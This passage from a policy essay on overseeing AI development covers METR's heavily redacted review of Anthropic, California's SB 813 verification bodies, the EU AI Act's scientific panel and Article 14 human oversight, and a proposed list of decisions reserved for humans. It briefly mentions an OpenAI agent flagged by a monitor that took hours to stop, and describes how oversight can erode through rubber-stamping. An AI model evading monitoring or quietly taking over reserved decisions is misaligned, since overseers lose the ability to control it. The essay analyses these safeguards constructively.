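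METR had trouble getting evidence. Pistillo and colleagues call its review the most extensive independent assessment so far, but they say that most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which could gain from laws that require more outside testing, but anyone reading a report can see how much of it is redacted.

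Redaction can be reasonable, because the details might help a competitor or a thief. But if METR saw the evidence and only the public's copy is redacted, the public has to trust METR's account, which may be enough if METR has a good record and no stake in the answer. METR's competence hardly matters if it didn't see the evidence either. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to the government and that independent assessors check those reports. An official could then read the parts that the public can't.

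The dropped check is harder to excuse. An assessor who depends on a company's cooperation can object or withdraw when the scope shrinks, but can't insist on an answer. A company that can drop questions can drop the ones it would do badly on. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, concerns independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check AI developers against safety standards. They would certify facts more regularly than a one-time assessment does. If developers can pick and pay their own verifier, they will be tempted to look for a lenient one, just as GAO's investigators looked for ethics boards that asked for little paperwork. A state agency could prevent this by assigning the verifiers, or by sending all of them the same flawed model and dropping those that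 approve it.

An early version of the bill, from 2025, would have given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. This would have made a verifier's finding more like permission, because it would have taken a remedy away from people who had no part in choosing the verifier. Utah avoided this problem by leaving patients' right to sue intact.

### The European Union's experts and overseers

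The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts, whom the European Commission selects for their knowledge and who must be independent of AI developers. The panel's main power is to send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a widely used model poses a serious risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The Commission can then investigate and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn.

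This arrangement sensibly separates expertise from authority. The panel's experts assess how dangerous a model is, and the Commission, which answers to elected governments and a parliament, decides what to do about it. The weakness is that the panel can't refuse anything, so if the Commission ignores an alert, the experts can only try again.

Article 14 of the same law covers the person who oversees an AI system while it is in use. It applies to "high-risk" systems and was due to take effect in August 2026, although the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it. Developers must design such a system so that the person can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. An organization that uses the system must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary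 competence, training and authority.

High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. The grid AI might not count, because it writes the rules that other equipment follows. If it does count, Article 14 provides for refusal better than almost any other arrangement, since the overseer must have a way to say no. It does less to ensure that she knows when to refuse. The analysts in the Anthropic trial could reject their agent's advice at any time, but usually didn't. Warning people about overreliance helps, but a company could meet that requirement with a slide in a training course.

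For identifying people remotely by their faces or other features, the rule usually also requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring two people helps only if each looks at the images separately.

For many high-risk systems, the Act lets people ask for an explanation when an organization uses the system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. It exempts critical infrastructure, including electricity. A person turned down for a loan could ask what part the AI played, but a ventilator user whose district lost power would have no right to ask. She could complain to a national authority, which is slower and doesn't guarantee her an answer.

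| Body | What its decision does | Where it does worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI office | Permits, by lifting state rules for one company | Evidence, much of which comes from the company and doctors on its team |
| Company officers and safety committees | Permit training, use and release | Whom they act for, and whether outsiders can object |
| METR | Certifies facts about a company | Evidence, because the company controls access |
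| California's verification organizations | Certify that a developer meets a standard | Whom they act for, if developers choose and pay them |
| EU scientific panel | Certifies a danger | Refusal, since it can only warn |
| Human overseer under Article 14 | Permits or stops a system's use from moment to moment | Understanding, if the overseer relies on the AI's own account |

### Decisions that only people may make

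None of these arrangements determines which decisions an AI may take over. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies list the decisions they will reserve for humans because the effects would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong. Examples include starting a very large training run, deploying a new model internally, and weakening the monitoring of AI agents. Companies would also report any case where an AI made one of these decisions anyway.

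A list would make it harder for companies to hand over decisions gradually without anyone noticing. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work and approved the results. But a manager who has approved 200 good proposals in a row will be tempted to let the next one through automatically, and the company may stop asking for her approval without ever formally deciding to.

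The case against a list is that people are slow. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for the work and ten waiting for approvals. Dropping the approvals would save 10% of the time. If AI then does the work in nine days, the project takes 19 days, and dropping them would save more than half. So as AI gets better, waiting for each human decision takes up a larger share of the project. Anthropic reports that its AI spends about 80% of the time in its work sessions waiting for a person. Without the waiting, the sessions could run up to five times as fast.

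Competition makes this delay harder to accept. AI companies expect that once their models help build the next ones, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. A company that keeps people in charge may fear losing to one that doesn't. Delay also harms the public. Utah's officials allowed the acne pilot partly because patients face long waits and high prices, and requiring a doctor in every decision would not reduce either.

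However, most of that waiting has little to do with the decisions on such a list. An agent may be waiting for someone to answer a routine question or come back from lunch. If the reserved decisions account for two of the 80 percentage points, a company that got rid of all the other waiting would work about 4.5 times as fast, instead of five. Keeping people in charge of the most dangerous choices is worth that small loss of speed. Speed is a much stronger objection to a long list, which would also encourage rubber-stamping, because people can't think hard about each of hundreds of approvals a week.

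The need for speed is also a good reason not to reserve every kind of decision. Pistillo and colleagues include shutting down AI agents among their examples of decisions to reserve, but people at OpenAI took hours to stop the agent that a monitor had flagged. Stopping an agent by mistake usually wastes some work, while leaving a dangerous one running could do lasting damage. It would be safer to let an automatic system stop an agent at once and require a person to approve the restart. Utah's rules for a severe reaction work this way, as do power grids, where equipment immediately disconnects a damaged line.

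A list that reserves only final decisions for people can still leave them with little authority. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people only set the direction. If AI also begins to set the direction, a person may have the sole right to approve or reject a training run but no part in deciding its purpose or which alternatives to consider. The list therefore needs to cover some earlier choices, especially what counts as success and what harm is acceptable.

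It also matters who writes the list. A company that writes its own can shorten it when a competitor gets ahead, and the people the company puts at risk have no say. In the grid case, the legislature could write the list. It might let the AI adjust voltages from minute to minute without asking anyone, but require the regulator to decide on any change to how long a home can go without power, after ventilator users have had a chance to object.
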